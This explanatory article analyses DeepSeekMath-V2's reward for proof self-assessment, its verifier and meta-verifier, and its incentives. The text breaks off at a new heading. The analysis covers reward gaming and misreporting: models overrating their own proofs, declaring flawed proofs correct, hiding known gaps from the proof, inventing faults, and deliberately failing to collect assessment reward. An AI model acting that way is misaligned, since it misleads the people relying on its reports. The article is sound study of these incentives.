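# Rewarding proof-writing models for accurate assessment of their own proofs

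## Why do proof-writing models need to be taught to judge their own proofs?

A proof-writing language model proves mathematical statements in ordinary mathematical prose, as a contestant would at an olympiad. The best of these models now solve most olympiad problems, but they are less reliable at telling their correct proofs from their broken ones. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to address this weakness. After each proof, the model had to assess its own work and give it a score. Part of its reward depended on how close that score was to the one from a separate grading model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call the proof-writing model the generator and the grading model the verifier. It is not obvious from the design whether such a reward makes a generator admit gaps honestly or only teaches it to predict the verifier's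 score.

### What a reward for the final answer misses

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model produces several responses to a problem, and a program or a second model scores them. Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Any behavior that earns high scores becomes more common, whether or not the designers intended it.

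DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each problem, then makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and only the first attempt becomes more likely. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

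Contest problems that end in a number are easy to score because a program can compare the model's last line with an answer key. According to Shao and colleagues, this scoring was enough for leading models to reach the ceiling of AIME and HMMT in about a year. Both are American contests that mainly grade final answers.

But a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs and had 13 judges, former olympiad contestants or national finalists, mark each one correct or incorrect. On one set of problems with numerical answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found the right answer about equally often. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct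 proof. A reward based only on final answers would have scored the two models about the same.

Many theorems have no numerical answer. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the conclusion is already in the question, so a proof can't be graded by checking a final answer against a key. In early 2025, models with strong results on numerical contests did badly on such tasks. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that the best score among models released before that contest was just below 5%. Models have since become much better at writing olympiad proofs, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest.

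### Prose proofs and Lean proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs without relying on a reader's judgment. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. If the file compiles with no gaps or extra assumptions, the formal statement is proved. A model could be rewarded simply for writing files that compile.

However, models have been much better at writing proofs in prose than in Lean. On a set of university-level contest problems, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% in prose, while the best specialised Lean model in their comparison proved less than 19%. Seed-Prover, a private system that works through many steps with tools, had reached 50%. The gap was still wide for research mathematics in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 produced a valid Lean proof for only 17% of the statements in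 a MathArena test drawn from recent papers. This was a severe test, since a single problem can require thousands of lines of code.

Lean has since become more widely used. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the three it later withdrew all came from the group without Lean proofs. Even so, a person or a model still has to read the written proof when the Lean file compiles. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, point out that Lean's main library lacks many of the objects geometers work with, so some of their certificates take geometric facts as assumptions. They add that Lean guarantees the formal statement but cannot show that it matches the conjecture in the original paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add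 up* reports a related mismatch in a prominent result. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem.

### Training a model to grade proofs

DeepSeek's verifier grades on three levels. Take the theorem that the sum of two odd integers is even. These three invented proofs would earn the three scores:

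- Score 1, complete and rigorous: "Let the numbers be 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, with j and k integers. Their sum is 2(j + k + 1). Since j + k + 1 is an integer, the sum is even."
- Score 0.5, sound overall but with a minor error or omission: "Let the numbers be 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, with j and k integers. Their sum is 2(j + k + 2), so it is even." The method works, but the formula contains a slip.
- Score 0, fatally flawed: "Let both numbers be 2k + 1. Their sum is 2(2k + 1), so it is even." This covers only the case in which the two numbers are equal.

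Every proof reaches a true conclusion, and the last reads about as smoothly as the first. The rubric also restricts a common shortcut. A proof that relies on a result from the literature can't score 1 unless it proves that result too.

To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 problems from the contest site Art of Problem Solving, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. For each scored proof, the verifier wrote an analysis listing the faults and gave its own score. Its reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, so a score of 0.5 where the expert gave 0 would receive a reward of 0.5.

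This reward depends on the verifier's score, not on whether its objections are correct. Suppose the verifier gives the last proof above a 0 on the grounds that 2(2k + 1) is not even. The objection is false, but the score is right, so the verifier receives full reward. Nothing in the training discourages it from inventing faults in proofs that really are bad.

DeepSeek's remedy was a second grader, the meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of analyses on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier on those ratings. They then multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

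R<sub>V</sub> = R<sub>format</sub> × R<sub>score</sub> × R<sub>meta</sub>

The first factor checks that the response has the required form, the second measures how close the score is to the expert's, and the third is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the factors are multiplied, a correct score with a worthless analysis now earns no reward. On proofs held back from training, the mean quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But those quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. The verifier could have become better at finding faults, or better at matching what the meta-verifier tends to rate highly, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the rise.

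Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem as DeepSeek when they trained verifiers on a bare correct-or-incorrect verdict in *ProofVerifier*. Even a random guess earns that reward half the time, so training reinforced garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. In the runs that collapsed, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 training steps of the first visible symptoms. The team added a judge that rejects responses with loops, repetitions or abrupt conclusions. This judge checks only the surface of the text, so it is a weaker safeguard than DeepSeek's, which examines the faults themselves. Yang and colleagues also noticed that verifiers tend to be permissive early in training, because accepting a proof takes a few lines while rejecting one requires locating the error.

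Expert scores are slow to collect, and in the last two rounds of training DeepSeek replaced them entirely with an automated procedure. The verifier wrote many independent analyses of each new proof, and meta-verification confirmed or dismissed the faults they reported. The proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a legitimate fault. Shao and colleagues say that in quality checks the scores agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no rate of agreement.

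### The generator's blind spot

Once DeepSeek had a working verifier, it first rewarded the generator with the verifier's score for each proof. But a generator rarely solves a hard olympiad problem in one attempt, so it also has to revise its proofs. It could improve a proof when the verifier supplied a list of faults. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and analyse it in a single response, however, it tended to label the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. A model that revises until it can find no more faults will stop too early if it can't find the faults in its own proofs.

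Shao and colleagues report this as an observation, without a figure. Lack of skill is probably not the whole explanation, since each generator in their training scheme starts as a copy of the verifier. But if the reward depends only on proof quality, the generator gets no reward for using the verifier's skill in the part of its response that judges its own proof. They therefore made the reward depend on the self-assessment too.

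Independent evidence from 2025 supports this. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions by six models and found only 114 in which the model said it could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3, and even o3 was more likely to write a wrong proof than to say it could not solve a problem. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), discussing the same corpus, notes that the models behaved this way even when prompted to indicate uncertainty.

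The corpus also shows that models can learn to judge proofs but tend to judge their own less accurately. GPT-5 judged proofs with 89.3% accuracy, compared with a 90.4% agreement rate between human judges, and training with GRPO on the human labels raised a small open model's accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%. Yet three of the four models that judged both their own and others' proofs were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% accurate on those of the other three. These figures count both valid proofs rejected and invalid proofs accepted, so they don't prove that the models were always too generous to their own work.

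### Does it still hold for the models of 2026?

For its USAMO 2026 results, MathArena had three models grade proofs, including their own, and people then reviewed every grade. The figures below come from *Beyond Benchmarks*.

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
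| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Gemini and Claude each overrated their own proofs by more than 11 points, while GPT-5.4's grades were almost exactly right for every model's proofs. Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by more than its own, which looks like general leniency rather than favouritism. The contest has only six problems, and the models graded finished proofs in a separate step, which should be easier than writing and grading a proof in a single response, as DeepSeek's model does.

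It is less clear whether models are especially bad at spotting their own errors. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attacking open problems, reports that coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would write a flawed proof and then verify it as correct. Using a separate call of the same model to check the proof reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This is an observation from practice, and the paper gives no error rates. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no sign of such a bias in its proof-checking task, but only 3 of its 24 models were given any of their own proofs to check, so the task was unlikely to reveal one.

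A harsher MathArena test asks for proofs of statements that its designers have altered to make them false. A model passes if its answer identifies the statement as false or admits to having no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for its predecessor GPT-5.4, 16.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this is deference to the user, since the request presupposes that a proof exists, and the models did not grade any proofs. The failures are still overclaiming, because the reader receives a confident proof of a false statement.

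By the autumn the strongest models were declining to answer much more often, at least when the set-up allowed it. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures from recent papers and let them answer "unresolved". After three rounds, the last with GPT-6 Astra Pro, 75 conjectures were still marked "unresolved". Between 15% and 20% of the solutions from the first two rounds failed a review by a fresh copy of the same model. All 17 solutions from the third round passed, but no expert checked any of them, and a lenient reviewer would also have passed them all.

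Khaitan and colleagues found that before GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra started work on 87 open problems it had picked itself, it predicted an average 61.7% chance of success, but it solved only 10.3% of them. After the attempts, however, the project claimed no solution for the great majority of the problems it had failed to solve. A separate copy of the model had to approve each solution before it counted, so this restraint reflects the whole procedure and can't be credited to the model that wrote the proofs.

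The best expert-graded evidence is from October 2026, when thirty reviewers assessed five systems on ten problems in First Proof (2026), a benchmark of unpublished research problems. Wrong solutions could score below zero, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that blank submissions and acknowledged partial results scored zero for correctness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's system built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. The system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

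## How does the reward pay for both the proof and the self-assessment?

To train the generator to assess its own proofs accurately, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek reward both the proof and the self-assessment. The verifier scores the proof and, in a separate step, checks the generator's assessment of it. The two results are combined into a single reward between 0 and 1, to which the proof contributes up to 0.76 and the self-assessment up to 0.24.

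### The instructions to the generator

Each prompt contains a problem, long instructions and the full rubric for grading proofs. Shao and colleagues want the generator to raise its reward by reasoning deliberately about its reward function, rather than by blind trial and error. But the prompt leaves out the reward formula and its weights.

The prompt instructs the generator to look for faults as it works and fix as many as it can. The final response should contain the generator's best solution, followed by a faithful evaluation of it. The generator should give itself a 1 only if it has found no issues. If it knows of a fault it can't repair, it is "totally ok" to present that fault in the final response. According to the prompt, the worst outcome is a wrong solution that the generator lies about or declares correct without careful checking. The prompt then warns, "If you cheat, we will know,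 and you will be penalized!"

The training can't fully enforce this warning, because the reward is calculated only from scores and ratings and so can't detect a lie. A generator that claimed a flawed proof was correct would lose the same amount whether it was mistaken or lying, and it would lose nothing if the verifier missed the flaw.

The generator must put its proof under the heading "Solution" and its self-analysis under "Self Evaluation". The self-analysis must cover the key steps and any steps the generator doubted. For a correct step, the generator explains why it had doubts and why the step holds. For a wrong step, it explains the error and how it affects the rest of the proof. It then scores its own proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's analyses have the same format, so DeepSeek can check both in the same way.

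### The four quantities in the formula

Write s for the verifier's score and s′ for the generator's self-score. The reward is then

R = R<sub>format</sub> × (0.76 × R<sub>Y</sub> + 0.24 × R<sub>Z</sub>)

where

R<sub>Y</sub> = s

R<sub>Z</sub> = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R<sub>meta</sub>

| Term | What it measures | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| R<sub>format</sub> | Whether the proof and the self-analysis follow the required layout | A format check |
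| R<sub>Y</sub> | The quality of the proof | The verifier, which reads the problem and the proof |
| 1 − \|s′ − s\| | How close the self-score is to the verifier's score | Subtraction |
| R<sub>meta</sub> | Whether the faults named in the self-analysis exist and justify the self-score | The verifier in the role of meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the self-analysis |

When DeepSeek trained the verifier, the format check was a yes-or-no test for fixed phrases and a boxed score. The generator's check presumably works the same way. Since R<sub>format</sub> multiplies the rest of the reward, even a perfect proof would then get zero reward if the generator left out its self-score.

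The same model scores the proof and rates the self-analysis. After training a separate meta-verifier, DeepSeek trained the verifier on the same expert ratings so it could do both. The generator's reward doesn't directly use human judgments or an answer key. A self-score counts as accurate if it matches the verifier's score.

In the generator's reward, DeepSeek adds the term for the proof to the term for the self-assessment, whereas the verifier's reward was the product of all its terms. A generator that fails to prove the theorem can therefore still get some reward by reporting the failure.

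### From a failed proof to a reward

Suppose the generator tries to prove that the sum of two odd integers is even and writes the flawed proof from the previous section: "Let both numbers be 2k + 1. Their sum is 2(2k + 1), so it is even." Under "Self Evaluation", it writes that the argument covers only the case where the two numbers are equal and so does not prove the theorem, and it gives itself a 0.

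The layout is correct, so R<sub>format</sub> is 1. The verifier reads the problem and the proof and gives a score of 0, which makes R<sub>Y</sub> equal to 0. The two scores agree, so 1 − |s′ − s| is 1. In its second role, the verifier confirms that the fault is real and serious enough for a 0, and R<sub>meta</sub> is 1. The total is

1 × (0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1) = 0.24.

If the generator had called the same proof complete and given itself a 1, the two scores would have differed by a full point and the reward would have been 0. If it had noticed the fault, rewritten the proof with two different integers and then given itself a 1, the reward would have been 1.00, about four times the reward for only admitting the fault.

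### The nine payoffs

With three possible scores on each side, there are nine combinations. The table shows the reward for each when R<sub>meta</sub> is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-score 1 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the matching self-score earns the highest reward. Each half point of disagreement in either direction lowers the reward by 0.12, so a generator loses 0.24 whether it calls a worthless proof perfect or a perfect proof worthless. The prompt describes false claims of correctness as the worst behavior, but the formula has no extra penalty for them.

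The rewards in different rows never overlap, so no self-assessment can make up for a lower verifier score. A proof with a verifier score of 1 earns at least 0.76, while one with a score of 0.5 earns at most 0.62. Even with R<sub>meta</sub> at 0, a proof that scores 0.5 earns 0.38, more than the best possible reward for a failed proof. The ranges would stay separate for any weights that make the self-assessment worth less than half as much as the proof. Shao and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.76 and 0.24.

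They claim that the design creates three incentives. A generator gets a higher reward for faithfully acknowledging its errors than for wrongly claiming to be correct. It gets the highest reward for writing a correct proof and recognizing that the proof is rigorous. It also benefits from finding and fixing as many issues as it can before settling on a final response.

The table is consistent with all three, but it assumes that the meta-verifier gives the self-analysis full marks. It also shows the rewards after the verifier has graded the proof, whereas the generator has to choose its self-score beforehand and may be unsure what grade the verifier will give.

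### What the meta-verifier changes

The meta-verification prompt sets out when an analysis earns each rating:

- 0 if every fault it names is spurious.
- 0.5 if some of the faults are real and others are not.
- 0.5 if all the faults are real, or it names none, but it misstates something or gives a score that doesn't fit the faults it found.
- 1 otherwise.

An analysis that identifies a bad step may describe the later conclusions as "not rigorously demonstrated", but not as wrong. In the example above, the generator would break this rule if it added that the sum is therefore not even. The rating of its analysis would then fall to 0.5, and its reward would fall from 0.24 to 0.12.

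A rating of 0.5 halves the self-assessment part of the reward, and a rating of 0 removes it. When the self-score matches the verifier's score, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score and self-score | R<sub>meta</sub> = 1 | R<sub>meta</sub> = 0.5 | R<sub>meta</sub> = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Both 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Both 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |

This prevents the generator from earning the full reward by guessing the right score and inventing a reason for it. It also makes some of the nine payoffs hard to reach. A correct proof with a self-score of 0.5 would earn 0.88 only if the self-analysis justified the lower score, but a correct proof has no fault to justify it. The generator would earn 0.76 if the analysis invented a fault, and 0.82 if it reported none, because the score then wouldn't fit the analysis.

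However, the meta-verifier's instructions limit it to checking the faults that the self-analysis names. If an analysis finds nothing wrong with a broken proof, the meta-verifier has to accept that part of the analysis "even if there are obvious errors". A false claim of correctness can therefore receive an R<sub>meta</sub> of 1, and only the comparison of the two scores penalizes it.

This weakens the first of the claimed incentives when a proof has a minor fault, because the generator gains by admitting that something is wrong only if it also says accurately what is wrong. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5. A generator that declares the proof flawless earns 0.50, while one that gives itself 0.5 and names only the real fault earns 0.62. If it gives itself 0.5 but names one real fault and one imaginary fault, it also earns 0.50. If all its objections are mistaken, it earns 0.38, less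 than it would for declaring the proof flawless.

One argument for this rule is that a vague admission of error does little to help someone repair the proof. The rule also made sense in training the verifier, which already tended to lose reward when it overlooked a fault, because it then gave the wrong score. But when a generator suspects a gap it can't locate, the rule makes admitting the problem riskier than calling the proof correct.

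### Where an admission appears

The verifier's prompt includes the problem and the proof but not the self-analysis. The self-analysis therefore can't affect the verifier's score for the proof, R<sub>Y</sub>, whether the generator admits a gap under "Self Evaluation" or expresses confidence in the proof.

The generator can earn less by disclosing a gap in the proof than by disclosing it only in the self-analysis. Suppose a long olympiad proof depends on a lemma that the generator couldn't prove. If the generator writes in the proof that the lemma is unproved, the verifier will read this, and the rubric then allows a score of at most 0.5, so the generator earns at most 0.62. If the generator instead states the lemma as if it were obvious and mentions the gap only in its self-analysis, the verifier has to find the gap unaided. If the verifier misses it, the proof scores 1, and the generator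 can earn 0.88 with a self-score of 0.5 and an accurate account of the gap.

The reward therefore encourages the generator to disclose known flaws in the self-analysis rather than in the proof. This does no harm if the reader gets the whole response, but someone who receives only the proof could get one with a known gap and no warning. Shao and colleagues don't report whether the trained generator disclosed fewer flaws in its proofs.

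A later NVIDIA system guards against the opposite kind of remark. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe how models built on Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote and selected proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For the final selection, the team prompted the judging models to ignore any self-evaluation, claimed score or remark to the grader inside a solution. But in several of the prompts for writing proofs, it asked the generator to present its strongest partial result and name the exact step that remained open.

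### One reward for the whole response

The formula has separate parts for the proof and the self-assessment, but training uses only their total. Under GRPO, a response's advantage is its total reward minus the group's average, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets out for a later general-purpose model. (One variant of that model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, reuses the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2.)

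*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the finished output, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO therefore separates better responses from worse ones without identifying which part of a response earned the reward.

Four invented responses to one problem show how this affects the self-assessment. Their average reward is 0.50, and R<sub>meta</sub> is 1 for the two accurate assessments.

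| Response | Verifier's score | Self-score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof, declared correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Correct proof, declared worthless | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | +0.26 |
| Flawed proof, fault admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| Flawed proof, declared correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |

Training would make the honest admission less likely, because the response containing it has a below-average total score, and would make the mistaken rejection of a correct proof more likely. In both cases, the proof score outweighs the assessment score.

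Mixing the credit mainly adds noise to what the generator learns about assessment, and this noise should largely average out over many responses. If the generator writes the same flawed proof many times, the proof adds the same amount to the reward each time, and responses that identify the flaw still receive 0.24 more than those that don't.

When a problem is too hard for the generator and every proof in a group fails, the noise from proof scores disappears and the generator is trained on its self-assessment alone. Suppose four flawed proofs all score 0 and only one self-analysis includes an admission of the fault. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.06, and the response with the admission has an advantage of +0.18. A reward based only on proof quality would give all four responses 0, and the generator would learn nothing from them.

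Moshkov and colleagues largely followed DeepSeek's reward but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-analysis a weight of 0. They trained on 9,597 problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which excludes most problems where every attempt would fail. Their complete system scored 30 out of 42 at the IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. A strong prover can evidently do without a self-assessment reward when other model runs check its proofs. The team didn't train a version with the reward, so we don't know whether it would have helped.

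The reward for assessment also affects how the model writes proofs. A blatant error is easier to assess accurately than a subtle one, so if both proofs score 0, the one with the blatant error is more likely to come with the 0.24 for an accurate assessment. Training then favors the whole response, including the bad proof. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) warns of a similar problem in models that state their confidence in an answer. If training optimizes accuracy first and confidence afterwards, a model may improve its confidence score by changing how it answers, for example by refusing or being evasive. DeepSeek limits this problem by rewarding proof quality at the same time and giving it more weight.

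*Confidence Before Answering* addresses this problem by calculating separate advantages for the answer and the confidence statement, and applying each only to its own tokens. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also separates the reasoning tokens from those of the confidence statement. The design in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) is closer to DeepSeek's because the model also writes an analysis of its confidence, but that analysis has a separate reward. Separate credit would make both accurate assessments in the table of four responses more likely, whether the proof was good or bad.

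Separate credit doesn't isolate the two skills completely, because the same parameters produce both parts of the response. A proof-writing model also looks for faults during its private reasoning, before it writes the final response. This search improves the proof and informs the self-analysis, so with separate credit the designers would have to decide which reward should apply to it. A single total reward credits the search for both effects.

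### The order of training

DeepSeek trained the verifier before the generator. It started from a version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp that had already learned from worked examples of mathematical and coding problems, and used reinforcement learning to turn this model into a verifier that could also do meta-verification. It then trained a copy of the verifier to write proofs and assess them, with the original verifier supplying the scores.

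This sequence then repeats. A stronger generator writes proofs whose faults are harder to find, and the verifier may miss them in a single attempt. Once labelled, these proofs become new training data for the verifier. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines the proof-writing and grading skills of the previous round. DeepSeek combined them by rejection fine-tuning, which samples many responses, discards those that fail a check and trains the model to imitate the rest. The next generator starts from the improved verifier, which also grades its work.

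Because of this order, the generator starts each round with the parameters of a model just trained to find faults in proofs, so it doesn't have to learn grading from scratch. The self-assessment reward encourages it to apply that skill to its own proofs. But the generator also inherits the verifier's tendency to make certain mistakes, so both can give a proof the same wrong score.

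## What does the reward encourage if the verifier is always right?

Suppose for now that the verifier gives every proof the score it deserves under the rubric, and that the meta-verifier rates every self-analysis correctly. Predicting the verifier's score is then the same task as assessing the proof accurately. But the generator must still choose a self-score even when it is uncertain whether its proof is correct.

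Shao and colleagues state the incentives they intended but don't calculate the best choice for an unsure generator. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are simple arithmetic on their formula, not a published analysis. They show that the reward favors genuine attempts over deliberate failures, but also that a generator whose proof has only a 60% chance of being right does best by declaring it flawless.

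### Full confidence at 60%

A 60% chance that a finished proof is correct describes the generator's uncertainty, since the proof is already right or wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, points out that a predictor with limited information or computing power can be uncertain about an outcome that is already fixed. Here, 60% means that among many proofs the generator would rate as highly as this one, 60% would be correct.

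Suppose the generator assigns a 60% probability to its proof being complete, 40% to it having a fatal flaw, and 0% to it having only minor errors. The table shows the average value of DeepSeek's agreement term for each self-score, and what that average would be if the formula squared the difference.

| Self-score | Average of 1 − \|s′ − s\| | Average of 1 − (s′ − s)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
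| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under DeepSeek's formula, the generator earns the highest average reward by giving its proof a score of 1, despite the 40% risk of a fatal flaw. The average advantage over a self-score of 0.5 is only 0.024 after multiplying by the weight of 0.24, but reinforcement learning can pick up small differences over many responses.

More generally, the best self-score is 1 if the verifier is more than 50% likely to give a 1, 0 if it is more than 50% likely to give a 0, and 0.5 otherwise. For example, if the chances are 45% for a 1, 30% for a 0.5 and 25% for a 0, the agreement term averages 0.60 for a self-score of 1, 0.65 for a self-score of 0.5 and 0.40 for a self-score of 0.

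This is a known property of absolute error. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a forecaster judged by absolute error does best to report the median of their beliefs, while squared error favors the mean. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew how the price was generated always predicted its true average, while a "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the price was usually well below its average. The statistician had a much lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61. When she adapted her forecasts to absolute error by predicting the median, which was less than half the average, her absolute error fell to 0.86.

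Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either disclose the scoring formula or say which quantity they want, such as the mean or the median. DeepSeek's prompt does neither. It defines each grade but doesn't specify how sure the generator should be before claiming one.

A reader therefore can't tell from a self-score of 1 whether the generator's estimated chance of being correct was 51% or 99%. DeepSeek's procedure for improving a proof over several rounds stops once the self-score is 1, so it could stop at a proof that is barely more likely to be right than wrong.

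A finer scale wouldn't solve the problem. If the generator could give any self-score s′ between 0 and 1, its average agreement in the 60% example would be 0.4 + 0.2s′, which is still highest at s′ = 1.

Squaring the difference would make 0.5 the best self-score in the example, but that score would be misleading in another way. In the rubric, 0.5 means minor errors, not even odds, and the generator has ruled out minor errors. It would be giving a grade it has ruled out because that grade is never off by more than half a point. The meta-verifier would also rate the analysis only 0.5, since it names no fault that would justify the score. That rating would cut the average from 0.75 to 0.375, well below the 0.60 for claiming full marks. The designers would have to ask the generator for a probability to learn how sure it is.

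Asking for a verdict is defensible because a generator has to decide whether to stop or keep revising, and always choosing the likelier verdict gives the fewest wrong verdicts. This is enough if wrongly accepting a proof does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. In mathematics, wrongly accepting a proof usually does more harm, because a false proof can mislead everyone who relies on it, while an unnecessary doubt only leads to another round of checking.

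Gneiting's analysis suggests a way to make the reward match DeepSeek's prompt, which treats false claims of correctness as the worst outcome. If the formula penalizes overestimates and underestimates at different rates, the best report shifts from the median to another quantile. Suppose the penalty for overclaiming were three times the penalty for underclaiming by the same amount. On the agreement term alone, the generator would then do best to claim a 1 only if it thought the proof had more than a 75% chance of deserving it. The drawback is that it would reject many good proofs, since its best self-score would be 0 even for a proof with a 60% chance of deserving a 1.

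### Suspecting a fault without finding it

The meta-verifier affects more than the hedged score of 0.5. Because it checks only the faults that an analysis names, it also affects a generator that assigns a low probability to its proof being correct but can't locate an error.

Let p be the chance that the proof is correct, and suppose that otherwise it has a fatal flaw. The generator has three main options:

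- It can declare the proof correct and earn 0.24 × p on average for its self-assessment.
- It can give itself a 0 without naming a fault. The score doesn't fit the analysis, so the meta-verifier's rating is 0.5 and the average is 0.24 × (1 − p)/2.
- It can give itself a 0 and guess where the fault is. A correct guess gets the full rating and a false one gets nothing, so guessing beats naming no fault only if the guess would be right more than half the time when the proof is flawed.

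If the generator can't make a good guess, declaring the proof correct is the best option whenever p is above one third. At p = 0.35, this earns 0.084 on average, while giving the proof a 0 without naming a fault earns 0.078. So even with a perfect verifier, the reward can favor calling a proof correct when it is nearly twice as likely to be wrong as right.

Under the prompt's rules, a score of 1 could mean only "I found no fault". The generator would then not be lying, but a user who takes the score as a sign of confidence would be misled.

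The reward also encourages the generator to find out whether an uncertain proof is correct. If the proof has an even chance of being correct, the generator can raise its average reward for self-assessment from 0.12 to 0.24 by finding out for certain, provided that it can name any fault it finds. Repairing a fatal flaw then earns another 0.76. A generator that searches well should therefore spend less time in the range of uncertainty where overclaiming is its best option. On the hardest problems, though, it may have to stop searching before it finds the fault.

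### Could it be worth failing on purpose?

A deliberately bad proof is easy to assess. The generator could plant an obvious error, describe it accurately, score the proof 0 and receive a reward of 0.24 every time. A genuine attempt might succeed, but the generator might also assess it incorrectly.

Write α for the weight on the proof and β for the weight on the self-assessment. Suppose an attempt has a chance p of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. If the generator chooses the better self-score and the meta-verifier gives it full marks, its expected reward is

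αp + β max(p, 1 − p).

When p is below one half, the generator gives itself a 0. Raising p then increases the expected reward for the proof but makes the self-score wrong more often, so the total expected reward changes at a rate of α − β. Above one half, the generator gives itself a 1, and raising p increases both parts of the reward. If α is greater than β, the expected reward therefore increases over the whole range of p.

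| Chance of a correct proof | Expected reward with α = 0.76, β = 0.24 | Expected reward with α = 0.3, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.344 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.448 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With DeepSeek's weights, a genuine attempt is better than deliberate failure even if its chance of success is only 20%. With the weights in the last column, it is better only if that chance is above 70%. Those weights would be especially harmful early in training. A generator that solves 20% of its problems would earn less if it improved to 40%, so training would tend to push it toward failing every time.

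The same condition is enough when proofs can also score 0.5. Let m be the average score of a genuine attempt. If the generator gives itself a 0, it earns αm + β(1 − m) on average, which equals β + (α − β)m. When α is greater than β, this is at least the β it would get for failing on purpose.

However, a milder preference for predictable proofs remains. Suppose the generator can write a proof with one small gap that it can identify. This proof would certainly score 0.5 and would earn 0.62 with an accurate assessment. The generator could instead try a more ambitious argument that will score either 1 or 0. If the reward depended only on proof quality, the ambitious argument would be worth trying at any chance of success above 50%. With the self-assessment included, that chance must be above 62%. This preference may be sensible, since a small gap that the generator has reported is easier to repair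 than a fatal flaw it has not detected.

### Rewarding a stated probability

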